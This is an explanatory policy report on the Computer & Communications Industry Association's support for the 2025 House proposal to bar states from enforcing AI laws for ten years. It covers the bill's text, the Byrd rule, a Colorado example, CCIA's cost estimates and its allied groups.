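# CCIA's support for the 2025 federal moratorium on state AI laws

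## What was the moratorium, and what is CCIA?

In May 2025, Republicans in the US House of Representatives proposed a ten-year moratorium that would stop states and cities from enforcing their own laws on artificial intelligence. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade association that technology companies fund to represent their shared interests, backed the moratorium on 13 May, saying it was "encouraged" by the proposal (CCIA, 2025). The House passed the moratorium on 22 May as part of a large budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the moratorium from the bill, and it never became law.

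### Preemption, reconciliation and the Byrd rule

Under the US Constitution, federal law prevails over state law when the two conflict, and Congress can also override state law on a whole subject. Lawyers call this preemption. Congress usually writes a national rule at the same time, which can be a floor that lets states keep stricter rules, as many do with the minimum wage, or a ceiling that prevents them from doing so. The moratorium came with no national AI rule of either kind. DLA Piper's *Ten-year moratorium on AI regulation proposed in US Congress* (2025), a law firm's briefing, describes preemption without any federal law on the subject as uncommon, though Congress does not strictly need such a law to preempt.

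The choice of bill mattered as much as the wording because most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to end debate, and Republicans held 53 seats. Budget reconciliation lets the Senate pass measures on spending, revenue and the federal debt limit by simple majority. A party with 53 seats can therefore pass a reconciliation bill alone, so it is tempting to include policies that could not get 60 votes.

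The Byrd rule, named after the late Senator Robert Byrd, is meant to curb that temptation. According to Covington & Burling's blog, Inside Global Tech, a provision is "extraneous" if it changes neither federal spending nor revenue, or if its budgetary effect is "merely incidental" to its policy goal. Any senator may object to such a provision. The presiding officer then rules on the advice of the Senate parliamentarian, and overturning the ruling takes 60 votes. Republicans would have needed at least seven Democratic votes to save the moratorium from an adverse ruling.

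### What the House text would have done

The ban was in section 43201(c) of the bill. Under the version the House passed, no state "or political subdivision thereof" (such as a county or city) could enforce any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems that had "entered into interstate commerce". The ban would last ten years from the day the bill became law.

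The moratorium would have barred officials from enforcing state AI laws for ten years. Legislatures could still have passed AI laws, and existing ones would not have been repealed. DLA Piper noted that it was unclear whether, after the moratorium ended, states could investigate violations committed during it.

The bill defined an AI model as a software component that uses AI to turn inputs into outputs, and an AI system as any data system, hardware, tool or utility that runs on AI "in whole or in part". Its definition of an automated decision system was broader still, covering any computational process derived from machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics or AI that issues a score, classification or recommendation in order to "materially influence or replace human decision making". A credit score from an ordinary statistical formula, of the kind lenders used long before chatbots,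 would seem to qualify.

There were two exceptions. One spared any provision whose violation carries a criminal penalty. The other spared laws that met all of these conditions:

- The law's primary purpose and effect was to remove legal obstacles to AI or to speed up its adoption, for instance by streamlining permits.
- It placed no substantive requirement on AI (on design, performance, data handling, documentation, civil liability, tax and so on) unless federal law imposed that requirement, or a general law imposed it equally on other systems that do comparable work.
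- Any fee or bond was reasonable, based on cost, and the same for comparable systems without AI.

The House-passed text joins these conditions with "and." Covington's lawyers, summarizing the earlier committee version on Inside Global Tech, presented them as alternatives. Under that reading, an ordinary consumer protection statute would be exempt because it applies to everyone. If a law must meet all the conditions, the statute would not qualify for the exception, since no legislature passed it to speed up AI. It would then survive only if courts held that a general statute does not "regulate" AI. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican and a leading defender of the moratorium, read it that way. IAPP (the International Association of Privacy Professionals) reported that, at a hearing the day before the floor vote, Obernolte said states would remain free to use laws against fraud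 and deception that do not single out AI. His reading is reasonable, but it depends on the meaning of "regulate" in the ban, and the exception as drafted offers little support for it.

### A worked example: the Colorado AI Act

Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed the Colorado AI Act in May 2024. Haykel's *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation* (2025) summarizes the act as requiring developers and deployers of high-risk AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The act also requires impact assessments and risk management policies. As of May 2025, most of it was due to take effect on 1 February 2026, according to Bracy's *Proposed federal moratorium on US state-level AI regulation passes House committee*.

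Suppose a company sells lenders across the country a program that scores loan applicants, and the program lowers the scores of applicants from one ethnic group. Under the Colorado act, the state could ask whether the company had taken reasonable care to prevent this.

Under the House text, the program is an automated decision system because it issues a score that influences a human decision, and the company sells it across state lines. The Colorado act regulates such systems, so the ban covers it. No exception applies, because the act aims to prevent discrimination rather than speed up AI, it imposes documentation duties and civil liability on AI in particular, and its duty of care is not a criminal provision. Haykel, an analyst at Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group critical of the moratorium, reaches the same result and rates the act "likely" to be voided. If the House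 text had become law in the summer of 2025, Colorado could not have enforced the act until the summer of 2035.

Colorado might still have been able to act under the moratorium. Daniel Pietragallo, a former senior assistant attorney general of the state, told an IAPP conference that officials could perhaps treat the same conduct as an unfair and deceptive practice and, as Bracy quotes Pietragallo, "leave the words 'automated decision making' out". In the loan example, the state would then have to show that the lender or the software company had treated consumers unfairly, without relying on the AI act's specific duties. Pietragallo also expected the moratorium to affect not only the AI act but the part of Colorado's privacy law that lets consumers opt out of certain automated processing.

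Haykel thought the moratorium would likely void several other states' laws, including an Illinois law against discriminatory use of AI in employment, a Utah law requiring businesses to disclose generative AI to consumers in some circumstances, and a California law requiring developers to publish information about their training data. Haykel rated this outcome only "possible" for New York's restrictions on addictive social media feeds for minors and Tennessee's protection of performers' voices and likenesses. These are an opponent's predictions, and no court ever interpreted the text. But the wording leaves little doubt that the moratorium would have voided laws that name AI and put civil duties on companies.

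Section 43201 offered no replacement for Colorado's duty of care. It contained no federal rule on discrimination, disclosure or safety for AI companies, and it did not require Congress or any agency to write one. Existing federal law would have continued to apply, including the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a narrow statute that President Trump signed in the week of the House vote. It requires platforms to remove sexually explicit images posted without the subject's consent, including AI-generated ones. Omer Tene, a partner at the law firm Goodwin, told Bracy that federal moratoriums are rare and have typically concerned specific technologies that federal law already regulates, such as commercial drones. He said this one would block state regulation of a very broad technology "absent any semblance of federal regulation". Tene also saw a conflict with *Murphy v. NCAA*, a 2018 case in which the Supreme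 Court held that Congress may not dictate to state legislatures what laws they can pass.

Supporters saw the gap as temporary. Obernolte hoped that the moratorium would not need to last the full ten years. Governor Polis, who had signed the act in the example, also supported a federal moratorium, which a spokesman said would give Congress "a chance to figure this out". But Polis had in mind a pause of two to four years, according to Covington's lawyers, while the moratorium in the House text would have lasted ten whether or not Congress acted.

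### The $500 million

The same section gave the Department of Commerce $500 million, available until 30 September 2034, to modernize federal computer systems with commercial AI and automation. Tying the moratorium to this money allowed it to be included in a budget bill. Obernolte told the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which drafted the section, that the provision was meant to spend the $500 million and that the moratorium was "a necessary term and condition" of doing so. Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chaired the committee, also described the ban as a way to protect the investment.

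That connection is hard to find in the text. The Department of Commerce was to spend the money on federal systems. States would receive none of it, so they could not escape the ban by turning it down. The ban also covered laws that would not get in the way of the department's purchases. It would have blocked Colorado's rules on loan scoring even if the department had never bought an AI product. The National Conference of State Legislatures, a bipartisan body, told Congress that the moratorium violated the Byrd rule. Covington's lawyers wrote more cautiously that the parliamentarian could rule the moratorium's budgetary effect merely incidental. The Senate later rewrote the provision to tie it to different federal funding.

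### Through the House in eleven days

Guthrie released the text on Sunday 11 May (Hendrix, 2025, *US House Committee Advances 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Regulation*). The ban in this first version, which Bracy quoted, covered "any law or regulation regulating" the listed technologies and did not mention interstate commerce. The committee began work on the text on 13 May, the day of CCIA's statement, so CCIA was welcoming the original wording, before the House had added any exception for criminal penalties.

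Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the committee's senior Democrat, moved to delete the moratorium, which he called a "giveaway to big tech". Republicans replied that companies, especially small ones, could not cope with a "patchwork", the industry's word for differing state laws that a company must obey at once. The committee rejected Pallone's amendment and, early on 14 May, approved the moratorium by 29 votes to 24.

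The bill then stumbled. The House Budget Committee voted it down on 16 May and reversed itself two days later, in a late-night vote that Tech Oversight's *ROUNDUP* (2025), a page of criticism from opponents of the moratorium, denounced the next morning. By the time the bill reached the floor, its drafters had changed the AI provision in three places:

| | Text of 11 May | Text that the House passed |
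|---|---|---|
| Laws covered | those "regulating" AI | those "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI |
| Technology covered | AI models, AI systems and automated decision systems | the same, if "entered into interstate commerce" |
| Criminal penalties | no exception | provisions that carry them stay enforceable |

A spokesperson for the Energy and Commerce Committee told IAPP that the changes followed talks with consumer protection groups. The changes were meant to protect enforcement against child sexual abuse material and preserve criminal penalties for abuses of AI.

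None of the changes would have helped Colorado, though some gave other states' laws partial protection. The extra verbs probably did little, since "regulating" had been there from the start. The words on interstate commerce gave some protection to rules that a state makes for its own agencies. Haykel thought the moratorium was unlikely to block a New Hampshire law of this kind, which bars state agencies from using AI to manipulate or surveil the public. The criminal exception mattered more, but it applied to individual provisions rather than whole laws. Virginia, for example, has a law on deepfakes (synthetic images, audio or video of real people) that makes their use for fraud or defamation a crime and also lets victims sue. The moratorium would have left the criminal part in force but might have blocked the right to sue.

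Representative Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, tried once more to remove the moratorium, but the House Rules Committee blocked the attempt. On 22 May the House passed the whole bill by 215 votes to 214. That margin is poor evidence of what members thought about AI, because the bill's taxes and spending drew far more attention and the moratorium never had a separate floor vote.

### CCIA and its members

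CCIA dates its beginnings to 1972, when the chief executives of seven technology companies set it up to lobby on technology and competition policy. In 1973 and 1974 it won open records in the Justice Department's case against IBM, its early opponent, and submitted a paper on the company's conduct in the mainframe business. About 25 years later it worked with regulators ahead of the ruling that Microsoft had abused its monopoly in PC operating systems. CCIA has also asked for federal regulation when it would open a market. For example, it lobbied for rules in the 1996 Telecommunications Act meant to create competition in local phone networks.

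CCIA's declared purpose is to promote "open markets, open systems, and open networks". Matt Schruers, its president and chief executive, joined around 2005, worked on legal and policy matters, and became president in 2019. CCIA lobbies in Washington, the states, the European Union and the United Kingdom, publishes economic research, and goes to court against laws it considers unconstitutional or harmful to innovation. It also runs a separate center for state policy, so differing state laws were already a large part of its work before anyone proposed a moratorium.

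CCIA had twenty members in October 2025, when it sued Texas over a law on age checks in app stores. Schruers named them in a declaration filed on 23 October, which the U.S. Supreme Court's *Appendix to Emergency Application for Vacatur* (2026) reproduces. The largest were Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta. Coupang, eBay, Shopify and the ticket reseller Viagogo run online shops or marketplaces, or supply the software for them. Uber, Waymo and Deliveroo sell rides or deliveries. The other nine were Intel, Intuit, Pinterest, Cloudflare, EchoStar, Opera, Nord Security, Zebra and Texas.net.

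Google, Meta, Amazon and Apple develop AI models, and Waymo builds self-driving cars. As of September 2026, CCIA's *Board of Directors & Executives* lists an Amazon representative as vice chairman and includes people from Google and Apple. Many of the other members sell or use software that sorts, scores or recommends, which the House definition of an automated decision system could easily have covered.

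OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude) and Microsoft are not on the list. The declaration came five months after CCIA endorsed the moratorium, so membership could have changed in between, but the list suggests that CCIA represented some of the largest AI developers in the country, though not these three.

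## What did CCIA say and do, and do its reasons hold up?

Most of the argument in CCIA's short press release of 13 May 2025 is in two sentences from Schruers, who said, "CCIA is encouraged by the proposed moratorium on inconsistent AI regulatory processes," and added that a "consistent approach" would keep American developers "competitive in the global marketplace". CCIA also said the moratorium would encourage companies to deploy AI.

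CCIA gave two reasons, consistent rules and global competitiveness, but no evidence for either. It did not name any state law that had hurt a developer, or any two that contradicted each other. It also did not mention that the moratorium would last ten years, or that no federal rule would replace the state ones. Schruers's phrase "inconsistent AI regulatory processes" makes the moratorium sound narrower than it was, because the House text would have blocked enforcement even if all fifty states had passed identical AI laws.

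### What else CCIA did before the Senate vote

Two weeks later, on 27 May, CCIA published *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025), in which its chief economist, Trevor Wagener, made a budgetary argument for the proposal "now before Congress". He put the benefit to the federal budget at up to $269 billion over ten years and wanted official cost estimates to include it. The argument suited a provision that had to comply with the Byrd rule, though Wagener did not mention the rule.

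Wagener wrote that the bill would spare state rules that were "nondiscriminatory and narrowly tailored". This overstated the exemption, because it would have been hard for a narrow, even-handed safety law to meet the House text's condition on primary purpose.

After that, the record contains almost nothing from CCIA, with no known letter, testimony or statement on the Senate's version of the moratorium or the vote that removed it. Other associations did comment at that stage. The Consumer Technology Association (2025) wrote to Senate leaders on 24 June, and TechNet praised a late compromise between two Republican senators.

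CCIA's *Lobbying Report* (2026) does not show whether it lobbied on the moratorium in May and June 2025. Organizations that lobby the federal government file quarterly reports, and this one, signed on 20 January 2026, covers the last quarter of 2025. CCIA listed "Artificial Intelligence" among dozens of other subjects, including patents, content moderation and export controls. It named two lobbyists and said they had contacted both chambers of Congress and several agencies. It did not list the budget bill or the moratorium, but the moratorium had failed three months before the quarter began. CCIA's second-quarter report would cover May and June, and its contents can't be inferred from the later report. Some filers were more specific at the time. A second-quarter report reproduced in Congress.wiki's *2025 second_quarter Filing* lists "AI moratorium" among the parts of the budget bill on which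 the filer lobbied.

Even an entry that specific would reveal little. The form requires subjects, chambers, agencies, lobbyists' names and one spending total for the quarter, but not which members of Congress the lobbyists met, what they said, which side they took or how much they spent on each subject. A CCIA lobbyist who spent June pressing senators to keep the moratorium and one who never mentioned it could both have written "Artificial Intelligence".

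### The fuller case of October 2025

CCIA set out its reasons at length only after the moratorium had failed. In September 2025 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked which regulations were holding back AI. CCIA (2025) announced its response, *Comments of Computer & Communications Industry Association*, on 28 October. Joshua Landau, CCIA's senior counsel for innovation policy, signed it. The filing does not prove what CCIA was thinking in May, but it is the best available account of why CCIA wanted preemption.

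Landau argues mainly that every additional legal regime makes AI more expensive to develop, which diverts money from the technology and keeps new firms out. If learning and meeting one state's rules cost a company $100,000, doing so in twenty states would cost $2 million, which Google could easily afford but a ten-person startup might not. The argument is plausible, but it is stronger for startups than for CCIA's largest members, because such costs would partly shield those members from competition.

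Landau also argued that existing law can deal with most of the harm AI might do, because problems such as discrimination and unsafe products arise in many industries. Landau said new rules should address only problems specific to AI, and that lawmakers should expect those rules to become outdated quickly. A rule written for one kind of image generator, for example, might be a poor fit for the kind that appeared six years later.

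CCIA therefore asked for federal legislation "at least partially preempting" state AI regulation. It argued that where Congress did preempt, it should do so fully, because a federal floor with no ceiling would produce the same "regulatory morass" as before. That follows if the problem is the number of different regimes, as CCIA held, since a floor that all fifty states can add to does not reduce that number. But CCIA was now asking Congress to legislate in chosen areas, a narrower request than the moratorium it had welcomed in May.

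### How bad was the patchwork?

CCIA's evidence for a patchwork is mostly a count of bills, and its counts differ. In the October filing, CCIA said it had tracked more than 1,100 state AI bills in the past session and that "nearly 200" had passed, but warned that its list might be incomplete. A month later, Wagener counted 1,134 bills and 131 enacted laws in 40 states in CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025). Reason's *Leaving AI Regulation to the States Could Strangle AI* (2025) reported about 100 measures in 38 states.

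Dates may explain part of the gap, because Wagener's data from the National Conference of State Legislatures was last updated on 10 July and would miss laws that governors signed later in the year. The rest probably comes from different definitions of an AI law. Either way, the number of laws is a poor measure of the burden on any one company. In a report of 20 November on state bills, CCIA (2025) discussed safety rules for advanced models, limits on chatbots for minors, watermarking, deepfakes and rights over a person's likeness. Few companies would have to comply with all of these. California, the state the industry complains about most, also has 3 of the 131 laws in Wagener's table, compared with 12 for Texas and 10 each for Utah and North Dakota.

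Conflicting state laws would hurt developers more. If one state requires a notice of 50 words and another a notice of 100, a company can write the longer one and use it everywhere. But if one state requires what another forbids, the company has to build two products or leave a state. Wagener's forecast depends on this kind of conflict, though he did not name any pair of conflicting laws. He wrote that each state could pass two or three AI laws a year, "each conflicting with one or more other states' laws", until adoption slowed "to a crawl".

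There is some evidence that businesses worry about this. In a coalition letter supporting the moratorium, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) cited its own finding that 25% of small business owners were not using AI because of legal or compliance concerns. It also reported that most small businesses feared higher costs from other states' laws. Even mistaken fears can keep a firm from buying software. But the legal concerns might equally be about copyright or customer data, and a survey of worries does not measure what differing state laws cost.

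State officials called the worry "overstated" in the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Proposed Budget Reconciliation Bill* (2025), a letter of 23 June to Senate leaders that the attorneys general of California, Connecticut, Delaware, New Jersey, Oregon and Vermont also signed. They argued that states copy each other's laws and coordinate. In 2002 California passed the first law requiring companies to report data breaches, and every state now has a similar one. Nearly 20 states have followed its 2018 general privacy law, and the officials called the resulting statutes "remarkably consistent". Privacy regulators from seven states had also formed a bipartisan group to share information. The officials added that it is not unusual for federal law to set only a minimum. Federal laws on medical and financial privacy let states go further, and California has done so.

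This is a good answer to Wagener's forecast that state laws will only diverge, but a weaker one to Landau's argument about cost, because "similar" laws still differ in their details and a company needs lawyers to identify the differences. The officials were also defending their own powers. And convergence on privacy does not guarantee the same on AI, where states were regulating many different things at once.

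CCIA evidently objects to strict rules as well as inconsistent ones, though its talk of consistency obscures this. The officials wrote in their letter that more than a dozen states let people opt out of automated processing that feeds into decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. In October CCIA called a California rule of this kind "disruptive". It also objected to the European Union's version, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, arguing that opt-outs make automation less efficient and shrink the European market for American AI. Article 22 is a single rule for the whole EU, so inconsistency does not explain that objection. Opposing strict rules is legitimate, but it needs a different defense, one that weighs a rule's burden on developers against its benefits to everyone else.

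### Consistency by subtraction

The moratorium would have made state AI rules more uniform by removing them. The Institute for Law & AI wrote that it would have "virtually eliminated targeted state AI regulation and replaced it with nothing". The privacy agency and the attorneys general warned of a "regulatory vacuum" that would favor developers over the people whose data those developers use.

CCIA would presumably reply, as Landau did in October, that existing law already covers most of the issues. This argument is strong for discrimination. Federal law against discrimination in lending would still have applied to a lender whose software marks down applicants from one ethnic group. The argument is much weaker where only an AI law creates the duty, as with California's law on training data and Utah's on disclosing generative AI. The general laws that remained would not have been uniform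 either, since states have their own consumer protection statutes.

The October filing also contains a standard that the moratorium would have failed. CCIA proposed that the government regularly review regulations after passing them, as manufacturers review their quality controls, and said that a minor burden on AI would not justify scrapping a rule with large benefits overall. The moratorium would have made Colorado's and Utah's laws unenforceable on the same day, without anyone comparing their burdens and benefits. Congress might have used the pause to make that comparison, but ten years is a long time in a field where, by CCIA's own account, a rule can become obsolete in six.

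### Which rules were doing the harm?

CCIA had backed a ban on enforcing existing state AI laws. But five months later, when asked to name harmful regulations, it told the White House that it had "not identified specific regulations that are already in effect" with a negative impact on AI development.

CCIA then criticized California's privacy rules, which let consumers opt out of automation in "significant" decisions. The two passages are compatible if "in effect" has its strict legal meaning, because the agency had only recently issued those rules. But CCIA also said that states were applying existing laws to AI "in potentially disruptive ways", and existing laws are in effect by definition. That complaint is also hard to reconcile with its view that existing law is the right tool for most AI problems.

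The most charitable reading is that CCIA wanted to prevent harm before it happened. Companies have to prepare for a law before it takes effect, and Colorado had already passed one with a start date. Prevention is a reasonable aim, but it calls for some evidence that the harm is coming, and CCIA's main example, California, is mixed. A state agency's earlier draft there would have required risk assessments for all AI training, but the agency later limited them to systems that make significant decisions about consumers, which CCIA called "more reasonable". In New Hampshire, CCIA reported in November that the final version of a chatbot bill included several improvements that "stakeholders" had recommended. These cases suggest that states sometimes revise proposals in response to objections. CCIA was less successful in New York, where it asked for a veto after lawmakers passed the RAISE Act, a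 bill on advanced AI models that CCIA said would make developers liable for outcomes beyond their control.

### Would it have made American developers more competitive?

Schruers said that consistent rules "will ensure" that American developers remain competitive. The argument is that a large home market with one set of rules lets a company spread its costs over more customers and spend the savings on better products. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar, similarly warned in testimony to a House Judiciary subcommittee that "parochial, unneighborly state laws" could stall AI development.

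The moratorium was a blunt way to get this advantage. It covered AI in interstate commerce regardless of who made it, so Chinese and European companies selling in the United States would also have escaped state rules. It would not have changed foreign rules such as Article 22, which CCIA blamed for shrinking American companies' market abroad. American companies had also built their position while states were free to regulate. In the October filing, CCIA credited its members with the transformer, the design behind modern language models, and with two of the main software toolkits for building AI.

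That history does not settle the question, since most state AI laws are recent and their effects may come later. The state officials countered that California had become one of the world's largest economies despite strict privacy laws, but it might have grown faster without them. Neither side offered a measurement of how state AI laws affect American companies' ability to compete with foreign ones.

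### The $600 billion estimate

In late November 2025, when Congress was considering attaching preemption to the annual defense bill, Wagener estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. The estimate has two parts.

The smaller part, $39 billion, comes from cheaper contracting. The government would spend about $1.3 trillion over ten years on professional services such as consulting and accounting. CCIA's own research had found that AI makes the workers who use it 15% more productive. Wagener assumed that preemption would increase AI adoption among contractors by 20%, multiplied the two figures to get a 3% gain, and reduced the projected spending by 3%.

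Wagener gave no evidence for the 20%, and his multiplication works only if it means a rise of 20 percentage points in adoption. If adoption instead rose by a fifth, say from 50% of workers to 60%, the gain would be 1.5% and the saving $19.5 billion. Contractors would also have to pass the whole saving on to the government. Wagener expected competitive bidding to make them do so, and he called the estimate conservative because it left out other kinds of contract and future improvements in AI.

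The other $561 billion is tax revenue, and this estimate has a more serious problem, although its arithmetic is correct. Wagener started from a forecast by the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, that AI will raise GDP by 1.5% by 2035. He assumed that the gain would grow evenly from 0.15% of GDP in 2026 to 1.5%, or $659 billion, in 2035, and that the Treasury would collect 17.3% of the extra GDP each year.

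But the 1.5% is the effect of AI, and Wagener used it as the effect of preemption. Arnon (2025), in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, compared an economy that has generative AI with one that does not. The model can be written as:

productivity gain = share of GDP that AI affects × cost savings × adoption rate

Arnon took the adoption rate from the spread of earlier technologies such as personal computers and cloud computing. Arnon did not assume that Congress would preempt state laws, and published the model two months after the Senate voted the moratorium down. Crediting the whole 1.5% to preemption means assuming that, without preemption, AI would add nothing to American GDP by 2035.

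Wagener wrote that without preemption adoption would "slow significantly", pushing "most" of the benefits, though not all, beyond the ten-year window. He offered no evidence for that claim. The contracting half of his estimate assumes that preemption changes adoption by only 20%, and that workers are already more productive with AI while state laws are in force.

Suppose, then, that state laws would slow adoption enough to cut AI's contribution by a fifth. GDP in 2035 would be 1.2% higher instead of 1.5%, and preemption would be worth the difference. The table applies this reasoning to the whole decade, leaving the $39 billion as it is:

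| Share of AI's gain that depends on preemption | Added tax revenue | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (Wagener's calculation) | $561 billion | $600 billion |
| 50% | $281 billion | $320 billion |
| 20% | $112 billion | $151 billion |
| 10% | $56 billion | $95 billion |

Nobody knows which row is right. Wagener defended the total by saying he had used the most cautious of four forecasts. The other three were from Vanguard, Goldman Sachs and McKinsey. Using the lowest forecast makes the estimate of AI's effect on the economy more cautious, but it doesn't show how much of that effect depends on preemption.

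In an analysis he called "very preliminary," Arnon also estimated that AI as a whole could reduce federal deficits by $400 billion from 2026 to 2035. Wagener used Arnon's growth forecast but got a larger sum for preemption alone.

Wagener's own earlier estimate is another reason for caution. In May he put the added revenue at up to $204 billion, assuming that AI would raise annual growth by 0.4 percentage points. In November he assumed an increase of only about 0.15 points but got $561 billion, because he let the gains build up from year to year, whereas in May he had counted each year's extra growth only once. The November method is better for growth that lasts, but he also stopped presenting the figure as a maximum.

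The link between growth and revenue still holds. *Can AI Restore Fiscal Sustainability in the US*, a Brookings working paper, finds that GDP growth affects projected deficits far more than any other variable. Official forecasts have begun to include AI for that reason. According to Third Way's *How Will AI Impact the Federal Budget*, the Congressional Budget Office's February 2026 outlook already assumes somewhat faster productivity growth because of AI. Repeating Wagener's calculation on that baseline would therefore count part of the gain twice.

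Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) pointed out that the $600 billion rested on CCIA's own assumptions and was not an independent estimate. Wagener had earlier suggested ways to spend the money, including sending every adult citizen a $2,500 check, which by his figures would leave $3 billion. If Congress enacted both preemption and the checks, and a fifth of AI's gain depended on preemption, the two measures together would add about $446 billion to the deficit.

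## Who were CCIA's allies, and how closely did they work together?

CCIA had many allies, and several did more than CCIA to support the moratorium in public. NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, publicly backed the moratorium a day before CCIA did. On 12 May it applauded the text that the House committee had released the night before. It praised the committee again after the text advanced, and later wrote to the Senate in support of a "temporary pause" on state AI rules.

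The Consumer Technology Association (2025), or CTA, wrote to House Speaker Mike Johnson two days before the floor vote and to Senate leaders of both parties in June. TechNet, a network of technology executives, published a sheet of rebuttals to the moratorium's critics. INCOMPAS, a telecommunications association that has moved into AI policy, sent Guthrie a letter from its chief executive, the former congressman Chip Pickering. Pickering (2025) backed all of section 43201, both the $500 million and the moratorium.

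General business groups joined the effort on 9 June, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce sent its coalition letter to Senate leaders. Five other national associations, all from outside the technology industry, signed it, along with about 180 state and local business groups. The five represented career colleges, oil producers, the meat industry, wholesalers and makers of food equipment.

Among investors, the National Venture Capital Association (2025) wrote to Senate Majority Leader John Thune on 26 June. Bloomberg Government's *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws* (2025) reported that the ban was a top priority for Meta and for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, whose head, Marc Andreessen, shared posts in favor of it. But the largest technology companies said little under their own names. *The war is on for Congress' AI law ban* (Field, 2025) reported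 on 11 June that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Apple had stayed "largely quiet".

Conservative groups supported the moratorium for their own reasons. The Senate Commerce Committee, chaired by Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, quoted several of them in a press release, *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*. Americans for Prosperity said state laws would "crush startups". Americans for Tax Reform mostly praised the drafting, and said preemption should pass later if the parliamentarian kept it out of this bill. The Club for Growth said that states like California and Colorado "shouldn't regulate AI to death", an objection to strict laws whether or not they are consistent.

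CCIA's public effort looks small compared with these efforts. Its statement was five sentences long, including one about its own history, and did not ask anyone to act. Its budget article of 27 May was more substantial, but it was a single article. CTA asked named congressional leaders to keep the moratorium in the bill, and the Chamber recruited supporters in almost every state. This comparison covers only public activity, and CCIA's private lobbying could have been heavy or nonexistent.

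### The arguments CCIA left out

Most of CCIA's allies also argued for consistent rules and global competitiveness, but they added other reasons. The table covers their letters and statements on the moratorium in May and June 2025.

| | Named China as a rival | Small firms or startups | A federal law to follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCIA | no | no | no |
| NetChoice | yes | yes | yes |
| Consumer Technology Association | yes | yes | yes |
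| TechNet | no | yes | yes |
| Pickering, for INCOMPAS | yes | no | yes |
| U.S. Chamber of Commerce coalition | no | yes | "as necessary" |
| NVCA | yes | yes | yes |

China made the competitiveness argument more urgent, but none of these groups offered better evidence for it than CCIA had.

The small-business argument was partly a reply to the charge that the moratorium favored large companies. CTA, which said that 80% of its members were small businesses, told Speaker Johnson that the reverse was true, using the argument about compliance costs that Landau would later make for CCIA. That argument is plausible for a law like Colorado's, which applies to companies of many sizes, but it fails for laws aimed only at the largest developers. Bellan and Zeff (2025) wrote in *Congress might block state AI laws for a decade* that New York's RAISE Act would require large AI labs to publish safety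 reports. A startup with ten employees would gain little from blocking that bill, but Google and Meta might gain a lot.

The Chamber also argued in its letter that state laws affect people in other states. It said companies want to sell one product nationally, so they will build it to comply with the states that regulate, and customers in states without AI laws will get the restricted version too. This undercuts the fear of conflicting laws, since one product would satisfy them all. It is still a reasonable argument for federal rules, because people in Wyoming can't vote in California and may not want its legislature to decide what software they can buy.

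The promise of a later federal law was the most important addition, because it answered the objection that the moratorium would replace state rules with nothing. The allies differed on how firm the promise was. NetChoice said Congress "should pass AI legislation" based on the principles of a House task force. The Chamber wanted Congress to have time to act "as necessary", which might mean passing no law at all. NVCA supported a moratorium "paired with" federal standards, though the bill contained none.

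Pickering went further and misdescribed the bill in his letter as a pause of "up to 10 years—or until Congress enacts federal legislation". Congress could have passed a new law to end the moratorium early, but nothing in the House text would have ended it automatically when Congress enacted federal rules. The moratorium he described would have been easier to defend.

TechNet had earlier proposed something closer to that, according to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*: a moratorium on state laws about developing frontier models (the most advanced AI systems) "until national standards are adopted". The House text covered far more than frontier models, but TechNet supported it anyway. TechNet cited its own poll with Morning Consult, in which 76% of voters favored a single national standard for AI development, and concluded that Americans "want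 this pause". That doesn't follow, because a voter can favor a national standard without supporting a ten-year moratorium that doesn't set one.

### Who endorsed only part of the package?

The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI) is the clearest case of an ally that showed more enthusiasm for the money than for the moratorium. By late June, Cruz had turned the $500 million into a program for states that required participants to pause their AI laws. In the passage that the Senate Commerce Committee quoted, ITI supported spending the money on AI infrastructure and called for a "predictable national framework", but did not mention stopping states from enforcing their laws. ITI did ask senators to "prioritize the AI provision", which included the required pause, so it was evidently willing to accept the moratorium.

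CCIA welcomed the moratorium without mentioning the $500 million in broadband funding, while INCOMPAS wanted both. On 6 June, INCOMPAS (2025) praised Senator Cruz for linking broadband funding to AI policy and called the two goals "inseparable". Many of its members build networks, so they had an interest in the money regardless of what happened to state AI laws.

### The list of 41 supporters

In June 2025 Cruz's Senate Commerce Committee published a *List of Supporting Organizations* naming 41 supporters of its AI provision. CCIA is not on the list, but Google and Meta are, along with NetChoice, CTA, TechNet, ITI and the Software & Information Industry Association, five groups that do work similar to CCIA's.

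The list has no stated criteria for inclusion. Two of the 41 "organizations" are government officials, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and White House AI adviser David Sacks. Another entry stands for "nearly 200" chambers of commerce. Seven entries, about a sixth of the list, come from a single U.S. Chamber of Commerce letter: the U.S. Chamber itself, the five national associations that signed the letter, and the entry for the "nearly 200" chambers.

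The list is also incomplete. It omits INCOMPAS, which had publicly praised Cruz's text weeks earlier, and OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke publicly against a patchwork of state laws that month. NVCA is missing too, although its letter may have arrived too late. CCIA's absence therefore does not show that it opposed the Senate version or had lost interest.

CCIA may be missing from the list because it did not write to senators. The seven entries from the Chamber's letter suggest that the committee's staff built at least part of the list from such letters, and CCIA is not known to have sent one. It had commented on the House text in May, before Cruz wrote his own. This is a guess, though, and it does not explain why Google was listed after staying so quiet.

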